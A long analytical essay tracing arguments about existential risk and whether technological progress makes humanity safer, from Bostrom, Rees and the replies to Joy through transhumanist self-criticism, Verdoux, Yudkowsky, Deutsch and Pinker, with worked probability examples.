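Bostrom argued that a risk depends on what people know at the time. He called the first atomic test the first human-made existential risk because people then couldn't rule out that it would ignite the atmosphere, although physicists now know that it could not have. According to Joy, a revised calculation before the test had put the chance at three in a million.

He sorted existential disasters into four classes:

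- **Bangs**: intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden accident or attack.
- **Crunches**: people survive but can never develop into "posthumans", his word for beings with much greater abilities and longer lives.
- **Shrieks**: posthumans appear, but they realize only a narrow part of what would have been possible and desirable, for example because one group has imposed its values on everybody.
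- **Whimpers**: a posthuman civilization gradually and irreversibly loses almost everything worth having.

Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by probability. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, then nuclear war, the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living, a badly programmed superintelligence and an engineered disease. He put asteroids near the bottom. As an example of the biological danger, he cited Australian researchers who accidentally created a mousepox virus while trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice. It killed every unvaccinated mouse it infected and half of the vaccinated ones. The researchers published their results in the open literature.

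The greatest risks in all four of Bostrom's classes came from human activity, but he refused to blame technology for them, because he counted a permanent halt in technological progress as a crunch, one of his classes of existential disaster. By his definition, giving up technology could not save humanity. A reader who would be content with a long, healthy and peaceful future much like the present has no reason to accept that part of his definition.

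Bostrom wrote that it would be "misguided" to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25 per cent, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He gave no time limit or calculation, but he said one could estimate the chance of success by assigning a probability to each kind of disaster and subtracting the total from one. He also considered the fact that astronomers have seen no sign of alien civilizations, which implies that some step between a lifeless planet and a civilization that spreads through space must be extremely improbable. If that step lies ahead of us, most civilizations at our level destroy themselves. But Bostrom acknowledged that it could easily lie in the past, for instance at the origin of life, so the absence of visible aliens is weak evidence either way.

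He also didn't think people could take much comfort from having survived so far. Only survivors can observe that they have survived, which biases the evidence through what is called an observation selection effect. Even if life dies out early on almost every planet like the earth, everyone who wonders about it will live on one of the exceptions. This is another reason to distrust Darwin's inference that the future is secure because the chain of descent has never been broken.

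### Rees on small groups

Martin Rees, a Cambridge cosmologist and Britain's Astronomer Royal, brought the argument about access to destructive technology to its widest audience in *Our Final Century* (2003). In the twentieth century, only a handful of leaders could have started a nuclear war. Rees expected new biological and computer technology to give ordinary citizens comparable power, and imagined "millions of independent fingers on the button of a doomsday machine". He thought one embittered loner with the mentality of someone who writes computer viruses might be able to cause a catastrophe without a terrorist network.

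Laplace's reasoning that a small yearly chance of a comet strike adds up over many years also applies to the number of people with access to a dangerous technology. Suppose that each person with access has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. If ten people have access, the yearly danger is about one in 100,000. If a million people do, and they act independently, it is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63 per cent. The danger rises even if nobody becomes more violent or careless. Better policing or a happier society would lower each person's chance, but that chance would have to fall by a factor of 100,000 to keep the yearly danger at one in 100,000.

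Rees doubted that the world would ever reach this extreme. He compared it to a very tall house of cards, which falls before anyone can finish it. Long before then, millions of people would be able to cause disasters on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks of the day, and repeated attacks might make society decay. Unlike extinction, this would leave people a chance to react. They might restrict access after the first few attacks, although Rees thought enforcing rules on science worldwide would be very hard.

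Rees wrote that the odds were "no better than 50-50" that our present civilization would survive the century. The subtitle of the British edition called this a threat to "Humanity's Survival", but Rees explained in an interview, Vision's *Our Fragile Future*, that he meant a 50 per cent chance of a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war, and that he thought it unlikely everyone would die. Tickell (2003), in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, reviewed the book favourably but doubted the figure, because he had more faith in human ingenuity and good sense once people recognize a problem. The Independent's review, *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, found the figure eye-catching but questioned its basis. Rees later bet against Steven Pinker on the danger from biotechnology.

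### What the estimates rest on

These figures cover different events and different periods, though readers often quote them together as if they measured the same thing. The last column gives the constant yearly chance that would produce each figure.

| Estimate | Event | Period | Probability | Yearly equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leslie's book | Human extinction | Five centuries | About 30 per cent | 1 in 1,400 |
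| Leslie's article | Human extinction | Five centuries | 40 per cent | 1 in 980 |
| Bostrom's paper | Extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of potential | None stated | At least 25 per cent | Impossible to calculate |
| Rees's book | A setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war | About a century | At least 50 per cent | 1 in 145 |

Even the people who made the estimates didn't always distinguish between them. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), Bostrom wrote that his 25 per cent applied to "this century", a limit that isn't in his 2002 paper. He also described Rees's figure as the odds that "we" survive the century, which sounds like extinction. Leslie changed his emphasis too, concluding in *Risking human extinction* (1999) that humans "may well have a good chance" of surviving five centuries.

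These numbers are the judgements of well-informed people who had thought about lists of possible disasters. They are not based on a frequency, since humanity has never died out, or on a model that anyone could test. They are better than nothing, but someone else could read the same lists and reasonably arrive at a figure ten times lower.

Bostrom also conceded in 2009 that the writers might be a biased sample, because people who think the threats are severe are more likely to write books about them. Suppose 1,000 scholars consider the question and only ten put the risk at 25 per cent or more. If those ten write the books, a reader will find ten experts who agree and never hear from the other 990. Bostrom still found the apparent agreement among people who had studied the subject unsettling, but this bias would produce such agreement. The writers also weren't independent of one another, since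 Joy quoted Leslie's figure, and Bostrom cited both men and thanked them for their help.

All this is a reason to give these estimates little weight. But the arguments that dangerous technology can be cheap to obtain and that some errors can't be undone could be right even if the true risk is far below 25 per cent. Bostrom said that a risk of about 1 per cent would deserve very serious attention.

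### The replies to Joy

Joy's essay drew the most replies, which challenged different parts of his argument. John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid answered within weeks that Joy had projected how technology would change without considering how society would change with it. They argued that the two develop together, because governments, courts, markets and protest movements redirect a technology while it is still taking shape. One of their examples was genetically modified food, which had looked unstoppable until the public objected. Joy himself had noticed that people were uneasy about it.

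This was a good objection to Joy's picture of a civilization with "no plan, no control, no brakes", and it gives a reason to distrust his forecasts. It has less force against his premise about access. Shoppers can make a company's product fail by refusing to buy it, but they can't stop someone from starting an epidemic that way. Brown and Duguid also relied on societies to notice problems and respond, and Bostrom's argument applies to that reliance when the first disaster could leave no chance to respond.

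Kurzweil (2000) replied that the new technologies were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. He thought giving up whole fields would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would continue it, while everyone else lost the knowledge needed for defence. He accepted narrower limits, such as a rule against building machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. He cited computer viruses as evidence that defenders can keep up, since security software had kept the damage small compared with the benefits of networks.

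Kurzweil attacked Joy's two weakest premises, that defences must fail and that relinquishment could work. Joy had given little evidence that every defence would be as dangerous as the threat, and a vaccine is usually much less dangerous than the disease. But computer viruses are a weak comparison, because defenders can study a virus and send out a repair after it has infected thousands of machines, whereas a lethal disease that had spread that far would already have killed thousands of people. If the technologies are inevitable, that is a reason to doubt relinquishment, but it doesn't make anyone safer, because the danger may be inevitable too.

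Bostrom took the dangers Joy described seriously but agreed that a complete ban was unlikely to work for a commercially valuable technology that requires no rare materials. With self-replicating machines, a single breach could be fatal. He preferred to change the order in which technologies arrive, which he called differential technological development. He thought states might have to use force, as a last resort, against a country that refused to control self-replicating machines. This suggests how much coercion Joy's proposal might require.

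In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, the philosopher Max More called relinquishment unrealistic. He admired Joy's courage in stating his fears but accused him of ignoring people who had studied these questions for years. As a transhumanist, More was also concerned about the people who would suffer and die while waiting for treatments.

Delaying a useful technology could lead to a very large number of deaths. Bostrom gave the world's death rate as 150,000 people a day. If a technology could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about 5.5 million more deaths. The world had about six billion people in 2000, so if we count only them, a year's delay would be worth it if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.09 percentage points. Counting future generations would make that threshold much lower. More's objection therefore rules out relinquishing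 useful research on a vague suspicion, but it doesn't show that Joy was wrong about any technology that is as dangerous as he feared.

None of these replies refuted Joy's claim that a self-replicating weapon that small groups can make would be harder to control than a nuclear bomb. Kurzweil even implicitly conceded to Joy that safety doesn't come by default, since his answer depends on people deliberately funding defensive research and overseeing dangerous work.

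## 2004–2010: Transhumanists question their own belief in progress

Kurzweil, More and Bostrom, who had answered Joy, wanted many of the technologies he feared. Over the next ten years, some of the most direct attacks on the belief in progress came from transhumanists. Most people in 2000 regarded self-copying machines and greatly extended lives as science fiction, so they saw no reason to hope for them or fear them. But anyone who seriously expected nanotechnology to cure ageing also had to consider what harm it could do.

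### Perpetual progress and accelerating returns

Max More and Tom Morrow started *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992, according to Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005). They meant "extropy" as a metaphorical opposite of entropy, the measure of disorder in physics. More, previously called O'Connor, chose his surname as a constant reminder to improve. In 1998 Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to make the movement more respectable in universities. It had about 3,000 members by 2005.

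The first of More's *Extropian Principles* of 1998, which Hughes quotes, was "Perpetual progress". It included "expanding into the universe and advancing without end". More meant this as a goal, though it sounds like Condorcet without the proviso about cataclysms. In a 2002 exchange with Kurzweil, he called a rapid change from human to posthuman highly likely but not inevitable, because some people might destroy the species with biological weapons or the culture might turn against change. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, More later described the movement's emphasis as the "possibility and desirability" of progress and denied that transhumanists had to think it inevitable.

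Kurzweil was much more confident. His "law of accelerating returns" holds that technology grows exponentially, and that in some cases the rate of growth itself keeps rising. He made this law part of a history of the universe in six epochs. He pointed out that the trend had continued steadily through wars and depressions, and took this as evidence that nothing could stop it. The record does show that disasters of that size did not stop technology, but it is very weak evidence about a disaster large enough to end civilization, because nobody would be left to record one.

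Many ordinary transhumanists sided with Kurzweil. Hughes recalls that they saw progress as an unstoppable train and believed that anyone who didn't board it would die. He thinks their expectations became more modest after the dot-com crash of 2000.

### Bostrom's Panglossian view

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) called the reasoning behind this confidence the Panglossian view, after Dr Pangloss, the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists that all is for the best. On this view, the past success of evolution, whether biological, cultural or technological, gives us good grounds to expect that it will continue in desirable directions. Bostrom accepted that the past trend was real and was willing to call it progress. But he objected that it might have been luck, and that even a trend with solid causes might not continue.

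He argued that it might have been luck, again using the observation selection effect from his 2002 paper. Suppose that on a gloomy hypothesis, life survives its early stages on 0.1 per cent of the planets where it begins, while on a cheerful one it survives on 90 per cent. If the two hypotheses had seemed equally likely beforehand, someone who picked one of these planets at random and found that life had survived there should favour the cheerful one by 900 to 1 (0.9 / 0.001), which leaves the gloomy one a probability of only about 0.1 per cent.

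But nobody picked the earth at random. If life began on a million planets, it would survive on about 900,000 of them under the cheerful hypothesis and about 1,000 under the gloomy one. In both cases, everyone who looks back sees an unbroken line of ancestors. The probability of seeing this is therefore 1 under each hypothesis, and the ratio is 1 to 1 instead of 900 to 1. On this reasoning, optimists lose one argument for their view but gain no reason for alarm, because observers learn nothing from their own survival about which hypothesis is true and should go on believing whatever they believed before.

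The calculation depends on a disputed rule about how people should reason from their own existence. Under a rival rule, the self-indication assumption, people should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. If each surviving planet produces roughly the same number of observers, the cheerful hypothesis implies 900 times as many observers, and the odds return to the original 900 to 1. The same rule also cancels the doomsday argument. But because a larger universe would contain more observers, the rule also implies that people should be almost certain, without any astronomical evidence, that the universe is enormous. Bostrom had rejected the rule for this reason in his book *Anthropic Bias* (2002).

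His argument also requires many planets. If life had begun on only one, the gloomy hypothesis would imply a 99.9 per cent chance that no observers ever existed, so it seems reasonable to count their existence as evidence against it. John Leslie had compared this to a prisoner who survives a firing squad of fifty marksmen. The prisoner could never have observed his own death, but he would still be foolish not to suspect that they had missed on purpose.

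The selection effect also can't explain away most of what people usually mean by progress. Around 1800, roughly four in ten children died before the age of five, and by the early twenty-first century fewer than one in ten did. Plenty of observers would have existed even if the old death rate had continued, so the fall is evidence that medicine, sanitation and better food work. The effect removes evidence only about events that would have left few or no observers, such as the extinction of early life.

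### Two futures with nobody to enjoy them

Bostrom spent most of the paper on his other objection, that a well-founded trend could still turn bad. He set aside sudden disasters and assumed life would keep becoming more complex and intelligent. He then described two futures in which everything valuable disappears anyway.

Both begin with uploading, a hypothetical procedure in which a machine scans a brain in fine detail and a computer then runs a copy of the mind. Uploads can copy themselves almost instantly and compete for work. In the future that Bostrom called "The Mindless Outsourcers", they learn to divide a mind into modules and buy the ones they need. An upload that rents a module for its accounts no longer has to know arithmetic, and it can hire others to do its talking and even make its personal decisions. Uploads that keep all their abilities gradually lose out to more efficient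 competitors. Eventually there may be nothing left except specialized modules and huge combinations of them, none of which is conscious. They could build a richer and cleverer civilization than ours, but nobody would be there to benefit. Bostrom objected to this future because the machines weren't conscious, not because they had replaced biological people.

In "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers stay conscious, but competition leaves no room for humour, love, art or friendship. They do only intense, repetitive labour to improve "the eighth decimal" of some measure of economic output.

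Bostrom had a serious argument for not ruling out these strange stories. People could have far more children than they do, for example by donating to sperm banks as often as possible, but most don't want to, because human desires evolved in different conditions and have not caught up with modern ones. Bostrom used this lag and the slowness of human reproduction to explain why incomes have been able to rise for two centuries despite Malthus. Average income rises only while the economy grows faster than the population. If uploads doubled every month, a single upload would become 4,096 in a year, while an economy that doubles every fifteen years would grow by about 5 per cent. More workers would speed up the economy, but they would still need energy and materials. Even a civilization expanding into space at the speed of light would gain resources more slowly than an exponentially growing population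 would use them.

Bostrom considered a hopeful reply based on biology, that art and play might survive because they help individuals advertise their qualities. Animals and people put a lot of effort into display because it is hard to fake. A peacock with a huge tail must be healthy, and a person who tells good jokes is probably clever. Bostrom answered that uploads would not need to attract mates, and that having an auditor inspect a mind directly would take fewer resources than display. He added that some displays have little value in themselves, such as the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl in the American Northwest, in which rival chiefs publicly destroyed large amounts of their own wealth.

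Bostrom thought that if evolution leads to this kind of competition by default, only a "singleton" could prevent it. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, which might be a democratic government, a dictator, a superintelligent machine or even a widely shared moral code that enforces itself. It could tax outsourcing and subsidize minds that are conscious and enjoy life. A country could not safely do this alone, because it would grow more slowly than its rivals. If it grew at 2 per cent a year and a rival that started at the same size grew at 3 per cent, the rival would be about 17,000 times larger after 1,000 years. But Bostrom acknowledged that a singleton could also make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

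At one point he relied on an inference much like the one he was attacking. He noted that political units had long been growing larger and more integrated, and wrote that if this continued, the logical culmination would be a singleton. He made this conditional, but his argument against trusting long trends is a reason for caution about this one too.

Bostrom said there was no strong reason to think either that evolution would lead to these futures by default or that it wouldn't. This refutes the view that progress is inevitable, but someone who thinks progress is merely likely can accept that both futures are possible and still expect a better one. The stronger part of his argument is that past progress happened while minds were human and reproduction was slow, so it is poor evidence about a period in which neither would be true.

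In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), Bostrom applied this caution to the word "progress" itself. He wrote that it is "far from a conceptual truth" that greater technological capability makes things go better. The claim is not true by definition, so people have to check it, and Bostrom warned that even if it had usually held in the past, they should not assume it always would. He preferred the term "technological development", but one of his readers noticed that he went on to write approvingly of technological progress in the same paper.

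In the same paper, Bostrom conjectured that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If he was right, the choice of word matters more, because people will obtain dangerous capabilities as well as useful ones. He added that having a capability doesn't mean using it.

### Verdoux counts the risks

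Verdoux (2009), in *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future*, noticed Bostrom's lapse and wanted transhumanists to give up the belief in progress altogether. "Philippe Verdoux" was a pen name of Émile Torres, who later became one of the harshest critics of existential-risk research. Torres (2009), in *Rational Capitulationism*, restated the case a few weeks later under the name Phil Torres. The paper contains three arguments, based on future risks, how people write history, and anthropology.

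Verdoux's argument about the future starts by counting existential risks. In 2002 Bostrom had listed 23 categories, including four for "something unforeseen", and Verdoux estimated that there were only one or two before 1945, mainly asteroids and comets. Kurzweil expected the revolution in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to culminate around 2045. On these figures, technology would multiply the number of categories by 12 to 23 in a century. Verdoux then assumed that having more risks makes it more likely that one of them happens, while conceding that this does not follow necessarily.

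That assumption needs more support than Verdoux gave it. Two independent risks of 1 per cent each add up to about 2 per cent, but 23 risks of 0.01 per cent add up to only about 0.23 per cent. The number of categories also depends on how finely someone divides them, because "engineered disease" could be one category or a dozen. And the list grew partly because people learned about old dangers such as supervolcanoes, which were as dangerous in 1900 as they are now but weren't on anyone's list then.

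A new risk raises the total if every other risk stays the same, but technology can also reduce older risks, for instance by letting people find and deflect an asteroid. Torres conceded that defences might grow exactly as fast as dangers, and said the paper focused on dangers deliberately. Torres also distinguished types of risk from instances of them. Ten laboratories that can each make a lethal virus represent one type of risk but ten instances. Counting instances is a better basis for the argument, because Joy and Rees were worried about the number of people with access to a dangerous technology, which a list of types doesn't measure.

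Verdoux also tried to show a rising trend from published estimates. The list starts with the chance of an asteroid impact, followed by President Kennedy's remark that the risk of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis had been between a third and a half, and ends with the figures from Leslie, Bostrom and Rees. Verdoux saw a "fairly unequivocal upward trajectory" in these figures. But they don't form a series, since Kennedy was talking about thirteen days and Rees gave 50 per cent for a whole century. Read literally, they would show the danger falling steeply after 1962.

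The conclusion may still be true. According to Verdoux's source, an asteroid one kilometre across hits the earth about once every half a million years, or a chance of 1 in 5,000 per century. Such an impact might well leave survivors. If human activity creates even a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction per century, it is a far greater danger than asteroids of that size. This argument requires an estimate of the human-made risk, which counting categories cannot provide.

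Verdoux also suggested that there might be an "existential risk singularity", a time when new dangers appear so quickly that survival becomes almost impossible. Verdoux reasoned that the gravest risks come from technologies that are developing exponentially, so the risks must be growing exponentially too. But a technology's risks need not grow as fast as the technology. The number of airline passengers has grown more than tenfold since the early 1970s, yet fewer people now die in crashes each year, because engineers and regulators learned from the accidents. The same passage implies a better objection to Kurzweil. He extrapolated exponential growth in the benefits of these technologies, so he needed a reason not to extrapolate the risks in the same way.

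### Who caused the problem?

Verdoux argues from history that transhumanists describe how technology solved a problem but leave out how the problem arose, often from earlier technology. Motorists adopted petrol cars partly to rid the streets of horse manure, but the cars then polluted the air. Edison's light bulb was useless until someone invented and built an electricity network. Companies also create demand for products that solve no problem, then count the sales as progress.

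The most interesting example is the plan to protect the world from runaway nanotechnology with an army of microscopic police robots. If someone builds these defences and they work, transhumanists will celebrate a great advance. Verdoux replied that people would only be about as safe as they were before anyone invented the threat, "except with more anxieties". This is a good argument against assuming that new technology makes people safer by default, because a defence makes people safer overall only if it does more than cancel a danger that the same research created.

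The argument goes too far as a judgement on all of history. Torres claimed that earlier technology had caused or enabled a "significant majority" of the problems that technology has solved. But people died in childbirth, from infected wounds and in droughts long before they had machines. Verdoux also treated heart disease, cancer and similar illnesses as largely products of civilization, so that curing them would only return people to an earlier state of good health. But these diseases cause so many deaths today partly because fewer people die young of other causes. It is fair to ask historians to count the harms of technology as well as the benefits, but the benefits could still turn out to be greater.

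### Were hunter-gatherers better off?

The anthropological argument compares modern life with life before farming. Kurzweil had asked who would want to return to the "short, brutish, disease-filled" lives of a couple of centuries ago. Verdoux answered that nobody was proposing such a return. Joy wanted to give up certain technologies, and the anarcho-primitivists, who reject civilization as a whole, admired the hunter-gatherers of more than 10,000 years ago.

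Verdoux relied mainly on the anthropologist Mark Cohen's *Health and the Rise of Civilization* (1989). Cohen drew on ancient skeletons, epidemiology and observations of modern hunter-gatherers, and concluded that health declined when people settled down to farm and that life expectancy rose fairly little overall until the nineteenth or even the twentieth century. He thought European city-dwellers of the fourteenth to eighteenth centuries may have been among the worst-fed, sickest and shortest-lived people in history. Someone who measures progress from that period will see a spectacular improvement and may wrongly assume that health had been improving all along.

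This is strong evidence against steady progress and against the idea that better technology always improves people's lives. It is much weaker evidence against the view that life has improved since industrialization. Cohen himself accepted that health had finally improved in the twentieth century, though mostly for well-off people in rich countries. The sociologist Ruut Veenhoven, whom Verdoux cites for the decline under farming, thought that industrial society had made life better. By 2009 life expectancy had also risen enormously in much of Asia and Latin America. Hunter-gatherers, meanwhile, were badly off by some measures, since studies of recent groups suggest that nearly half of their children died before growing up.

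The argument challenges the claim that power improves welfare, which most writers on existential risk accept. It has little to do with extinction. Whether or not hunter-gatherers were happier than we are, they had no way of stopping an asteroid, and we could still be about to destroy ourselves.

### Why Verdoux remained a transhumanist

After all this, Verdoux still concluded that people should develop the technologies that transhumanists wanted. The paper calls this position "rational capitulationism". Verdoux expected transhumanism to make self-destruction more likely but thought the alternatives would be worse:

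- Giving up whole fields would drive the work underground, as Kurzweil had argued. The knowledge and equipment for genetic engineering were already widespread, so amateurs would be doing it without the safeguards of a professional laboratory.
- The political theorist Francis Fukuyama wanted to allow most technology but forbid people to redesign human beings. Verdoux thought this ban would be just as hard to enforce, and that Fukuyama had no plan for technologies that serve both peaceful and destructive purposes.
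- Returning to hunting and gathering would mean mass starvation, since the earth could not feed its present population that way.

Verdoux's positive reason was that if the dangers of new technology are too complicated for human beings to manage, people with improved minds might do better. The philosopher Mark Walker, whose work Verdoux was developing, argued that disasters come from stupidity or viciousness, and that posthumans could be cleverer and more virtuous.

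Choosing by elimination works only if the list of options is complete. Verdoux mentioned differential technological development only in passing, though it was the obvious alternative for someone who accepted most of Bostrom's analysis, and he did not seriously consider tighter licensing or international inspection. Walker had compared relinquishment to the American prohibition of alcohol, which failed because anyone could brew. But Prohibition did reduce drinking, especially in its first years. A ban that cut the number of people working on a lethal virus from 10,000 to 1,000 could make everyone safer, unless the remaining thousand were much more dangerous than those who quit.

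The hope for wiser posthumans has the weakness Russell identified in 1924, when he imagined an injection that could make rulers kind or recruits ferocious. A drug that improves concentration would help a terrorist as much as a safety inspector, and nobody had a drug that improved virtue. Torres called the endorsement of transhumanism tentative and admitted more work was needed.

### Hughes and the new Declaration

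Hughes, a sociologist who had served as secretary of the World Transhumanist Association, welcomed Verdoux's criticism in March 2010. He argued that a scientific view of the world supports uncertainty about the future, not inevitability in either direction. But he complained that rational capitulationism "is not something that stirs men's souls". This is a reasonable worry about motivation, since people who expect to fail may not try very hard, but it has no bearing on whether Verdoux was right about the risks.

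Hughes had made a more useful point about fatalism in a 2008 essay that compared modern futurists to religious movements that expect the end of the world. He found that they tended to be too sure of utopia or catastrophe, and that either certainty could persuade them that human effort made no difference. He put Kurzweil among the optimists and the researcher Hugo de Garis among the pessimists. De Garis was certain that AI would eventually cause deaths on an enormous scale. Hughes's own view, which he called technoprogressivism, was that technological progress depends on political progress and that people have to work for both.

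By then the movement had changed its official statement, *The Transhumanist Declaration*. Baily, Sandberg and colleagues (1998), a group of 22 that included More, Pearce and Bostrom, had drafted the original. In the 1998 wording that Hughes reproduces, they argued that people who embraced new technology would have a better chance of turning it to their advantage than people who tried to ban it. They said it would be tragic if "ill-motivated technophobia and unnecessary prohibitions" prevented the benefits, or if a disaster or war involving advanced technology wiped out intelligent life.

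In March 2009, at Bostrom's urging, the board of the transhumanist organization Humanity+ adopted a version without these lines. The new text recognizes "serious risks, especially from the misuse of new technologies", and includes the sentence "Although all progress is change, not all change is progress." It also calls for reducing existential risks to be a heavily funded, urgent priority, alongside preserving health, relieving suffering and improving foresight and wisdom.

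The 1998 version already mentioned extinction, so the difference is smaller than Hughes's account might suggest. But it presented extinction as one of two possible tragedies and proposed nothing in particular to prevent it. The board dropped the general advice to embrace new technology and asked for money to be spent on safety. Hughes and Bostrom both voted for the change, but a board vote doesn't show how many ordinary members had changed their minds. Max More still treated doubts about perpetual progress as the view of "one or two" transhumanist writers, and cited Verdoux as his example.

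### Yudkowsky's good guys and bad guys

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, explained in *Raised in Technophilia* (2008) how a believer in progress could overlook the danger for years. When he was nine, he read *A Step Farther Out*, Jerry Pournelle's answer to Ehrlich and the Club of Rome. He grew up believing that history had good guys, the scientists and engineers who had raised living standards, and bad guys, who had opposed smallpox vaccination, steam engines and anaesthetics in childbirth. He particularly despised people who solemnly observed that technology has risks as well as benefits. He assumed they wanted either applause or an excuse to regulate a technology out of existence.

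In 2008 he still thought this suspicion had some basis. He cited an estimate that the slow approval of medicines in the United States prevented 5,000 casualties a year by keeping out harmful drugs, but caused between 20,000 and 120,000 by delaying good ones. If those figures are right, regulators should probably approve drugs faster, since they can also withdraw a bad drug after it has hurt its first victims. The same reasoning fails for a technology that might kill everyone. A 1 in 10,000 chance of killing the 6.7 billion people alive in 2008 amounts to 670,000 expected deaths, more than five times the highest estimate of yearly casualties from slow approvals.

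Yudkowsky first doubted his belief in progress in 1997 or 1998, during an argument about nanotechnology. Other enthusiasts claimed that impregnable walls of diamond-like material would make defence easy. He pointed out that diamond doesn't withstand a nuclear weapon, that attackers had held the advantage since 1945, and that nobody could secure even a computer network, where defenders can observe and control every bit. By the end he had noticed for the first time that intelligent life on Earth might not survive. Until then he had thought that individual lives were at risk but that the future was safe. He suspected that he had avoided the thought because he was attached to the benefits he expected.

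His account is a memoir, written ten years later by someone who liked to analyse his own mistakes, so it is weak evidence about other transhumanists. But it suggests why environmentalists' criticism had so little effect on him. Any caution felt like joining the opposition, and he took the danger seriously only when he found a flaw in an argument his own side had made.

Even then he kept most of his plans. He still intended to develop AI as fast as possible, but now because he thought it had to arrive before nanotechnology. In 2008 he called this a mistake and blamed himself for fitting the danger into his old beliefs without rechecking the conclusions he had already drawn from them.

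## 2011 onward: Deutsch and Pinker defend progress against warnings of extinction

Yudkowsky gave up the assumption that progress makes humanity safer by default after he found a flaw in an argument about defence. Two scientists later defended much of what he had given up. David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who pioneered quantum computing, argued from the laws of physics that growing knowledge is humanity's only lasting protection. Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, relied mostly on historical statistics and on the poor track record of people who had predicted disaster.

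### Deutsch's argument from physical law

Deutsch's main premise in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) is that if the laws of physics permit something, only ignorance can stop people from doing it. He argued that if people could never achieve some change, however much they learned, their permanent failure would be a regularity in nature, which scientists could test and explain. That regularity would be a law of physics, or follow from one, so the change would be physically impossible.

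From this premise he reached a conclusion about danger:

1. The laws of physics do not require people to die of disease, hunger or asteroid strikes. These evils continue because nobody knows how to prevent them, so the problems are soluble.
2. Every solution brings new problems. Nobody can foresee them all, because they depend partly on discoveries that nobody has made yet.
3. People can't build a specific defence against a danger they haven't thought of. They can only build up a general capacity to respond, which consists of scientific knowledge, wealth and institutions that let people criticize and correct mistakes.
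4. Slowing the growth of knowledge weakens that capacity, so a slower civilization is more exposed to whatever surprises it.

Deutsch recalled that someone told him in the 1970s that colour television couldn't last, because the red in every screen came from europium, a scarce element that the world would use up. Manufacturers later replaced the old picture tubes with other kinds of screen. Deutsch's acquaintance could estimate how much europium was in the ground but could not predict what engineers would invent. Deutsch had a similar complaint about the precautionary principle, which he called "blind pessimism" because it assumes that people are safe if they stay as they are.

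Deutsch wrote in *The Bright Side* that optimism is "a way of explaining failure, not prophesying success". The physicist Michael Berry (2011) found no "Panglossian reassurance" in the book when he reviewed it for Times Higher Education. Deutsch claimed that people can't stay safe without more knowledge, but he left open whether they will probably stay safe with it, so he didn't quite defend the safer-by-default assumption.

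### Solving a problem in time

Deutsch wrote that when people try to improve things and fail, it is always because they "did not know enough, in time". The qualification "in time" is important. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists had published the virus's genome. This is good evidence for Deutsch's third step, since researchers had spent decades developing the underlying technique without knowing this virus would appear. But testing and manufacture took most of the year, and by early December, when Britain authorized the first vaccine of this type, about 1.5 million people had died by official counts. With a much deadlier virus, eleven months could have been too long.

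We can treat this as a race between a danger and the defence against it. Suppose the defence takes ten years on average to find, the danger takes a hundred years on average to strike, and each has a constant chance of arriving at any moment. The chance that the defence comes first is (1/10) / (1/10 + 1/100), or about 91 per cent, but the chance of winning ten such races in a row is only about 39 per cent. If faster science halves both times, the chance of winning each race is still 91 per cent, so faster science helps only if it speeds up the defences more than the dangers.

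Deutsch's argument is very strong for natural dangers, because faster progress in physics doesn't make asteroids arrive sooner. It is much weaker for dangers that people create, because his main premise applies to weapons too. If physical law permits a virus that kills nearly everyone, somebody who learns enough can make one, and may learn enough before anyone else knows how to stop it.

Deutsch would object to the percentages because he thought people could not meaningfully assign a probability to an outcome that depends on ideas nobody has had yet. In *The Principle of Optimism* he points out that when mathematicians call a problem hard, they don't mean that they are unlikely to solve it. He also discusses a condemned prisoner who wins a year's reprieve by promising to teach the king's horse to talk. If the prisoner is going to escape through a new idea, he can't know that idea today, so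 he shouldn't plan as if it will never exist. This is sensible advice for someone already in prison, but someone deciding whether to build a dangerous technology can still avoid the danger, and the likelihood of escape matters to that decision.

Deutsch also answered the worry that open societies will publish knowledge their enemies can use. He argued that societies that suppress criticism correct their mistakes slowly and therefore learn slowly. Open societies can stay ahead, but only if they keep making progress, and a general slowdown would give up their one reliable advantage. This is a serious objection to any slowdown that only the well-intentioned would observe, but an enemy can copy a discovery it couldn't have made itself. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, passed information about the bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested its own in 1949, only four years after the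 United States. A lead in weapons doesn't guarantee a defence either. The United States has had some of the world's best physicists ever since and still can't stop a large missile attack.

Deutsch and Rees (2015) debated the question in person in *Optimism, Knowledge, and the Future of Enlightenment*. Rees was optimistic about technology but pessimistic about politics, while Deutsch held that all problems come from a lack of knowledge. He would count bad politics as ignorance about how to run institutions. His theory may be true, but it is very hard to refute, because after any disaster one can say that people lacked the knowledge to prevent it. The science writer John Horgan (2025) complained in *The Infinite Optimism of David Deutsch* that Deutsch's outlook is too easy to reduce to slogans.

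### Pinker's long-run data

Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* (2018) has far more numbers. World life expectancy rose from about 30 years in the mid-eighteenth century to more than 70. Roughly 90 per cent of people lived in extreme poverty in 1820 and about 10 per cent did by 2015. Worldwide deaths in battle fell from almost 300 per 100,000 people a year during the Second World War to less than 1 in the early twenty-first century. (The wars in Ethiopia and Ukraine pushed the rate back up to roughly 3 in 2022.)

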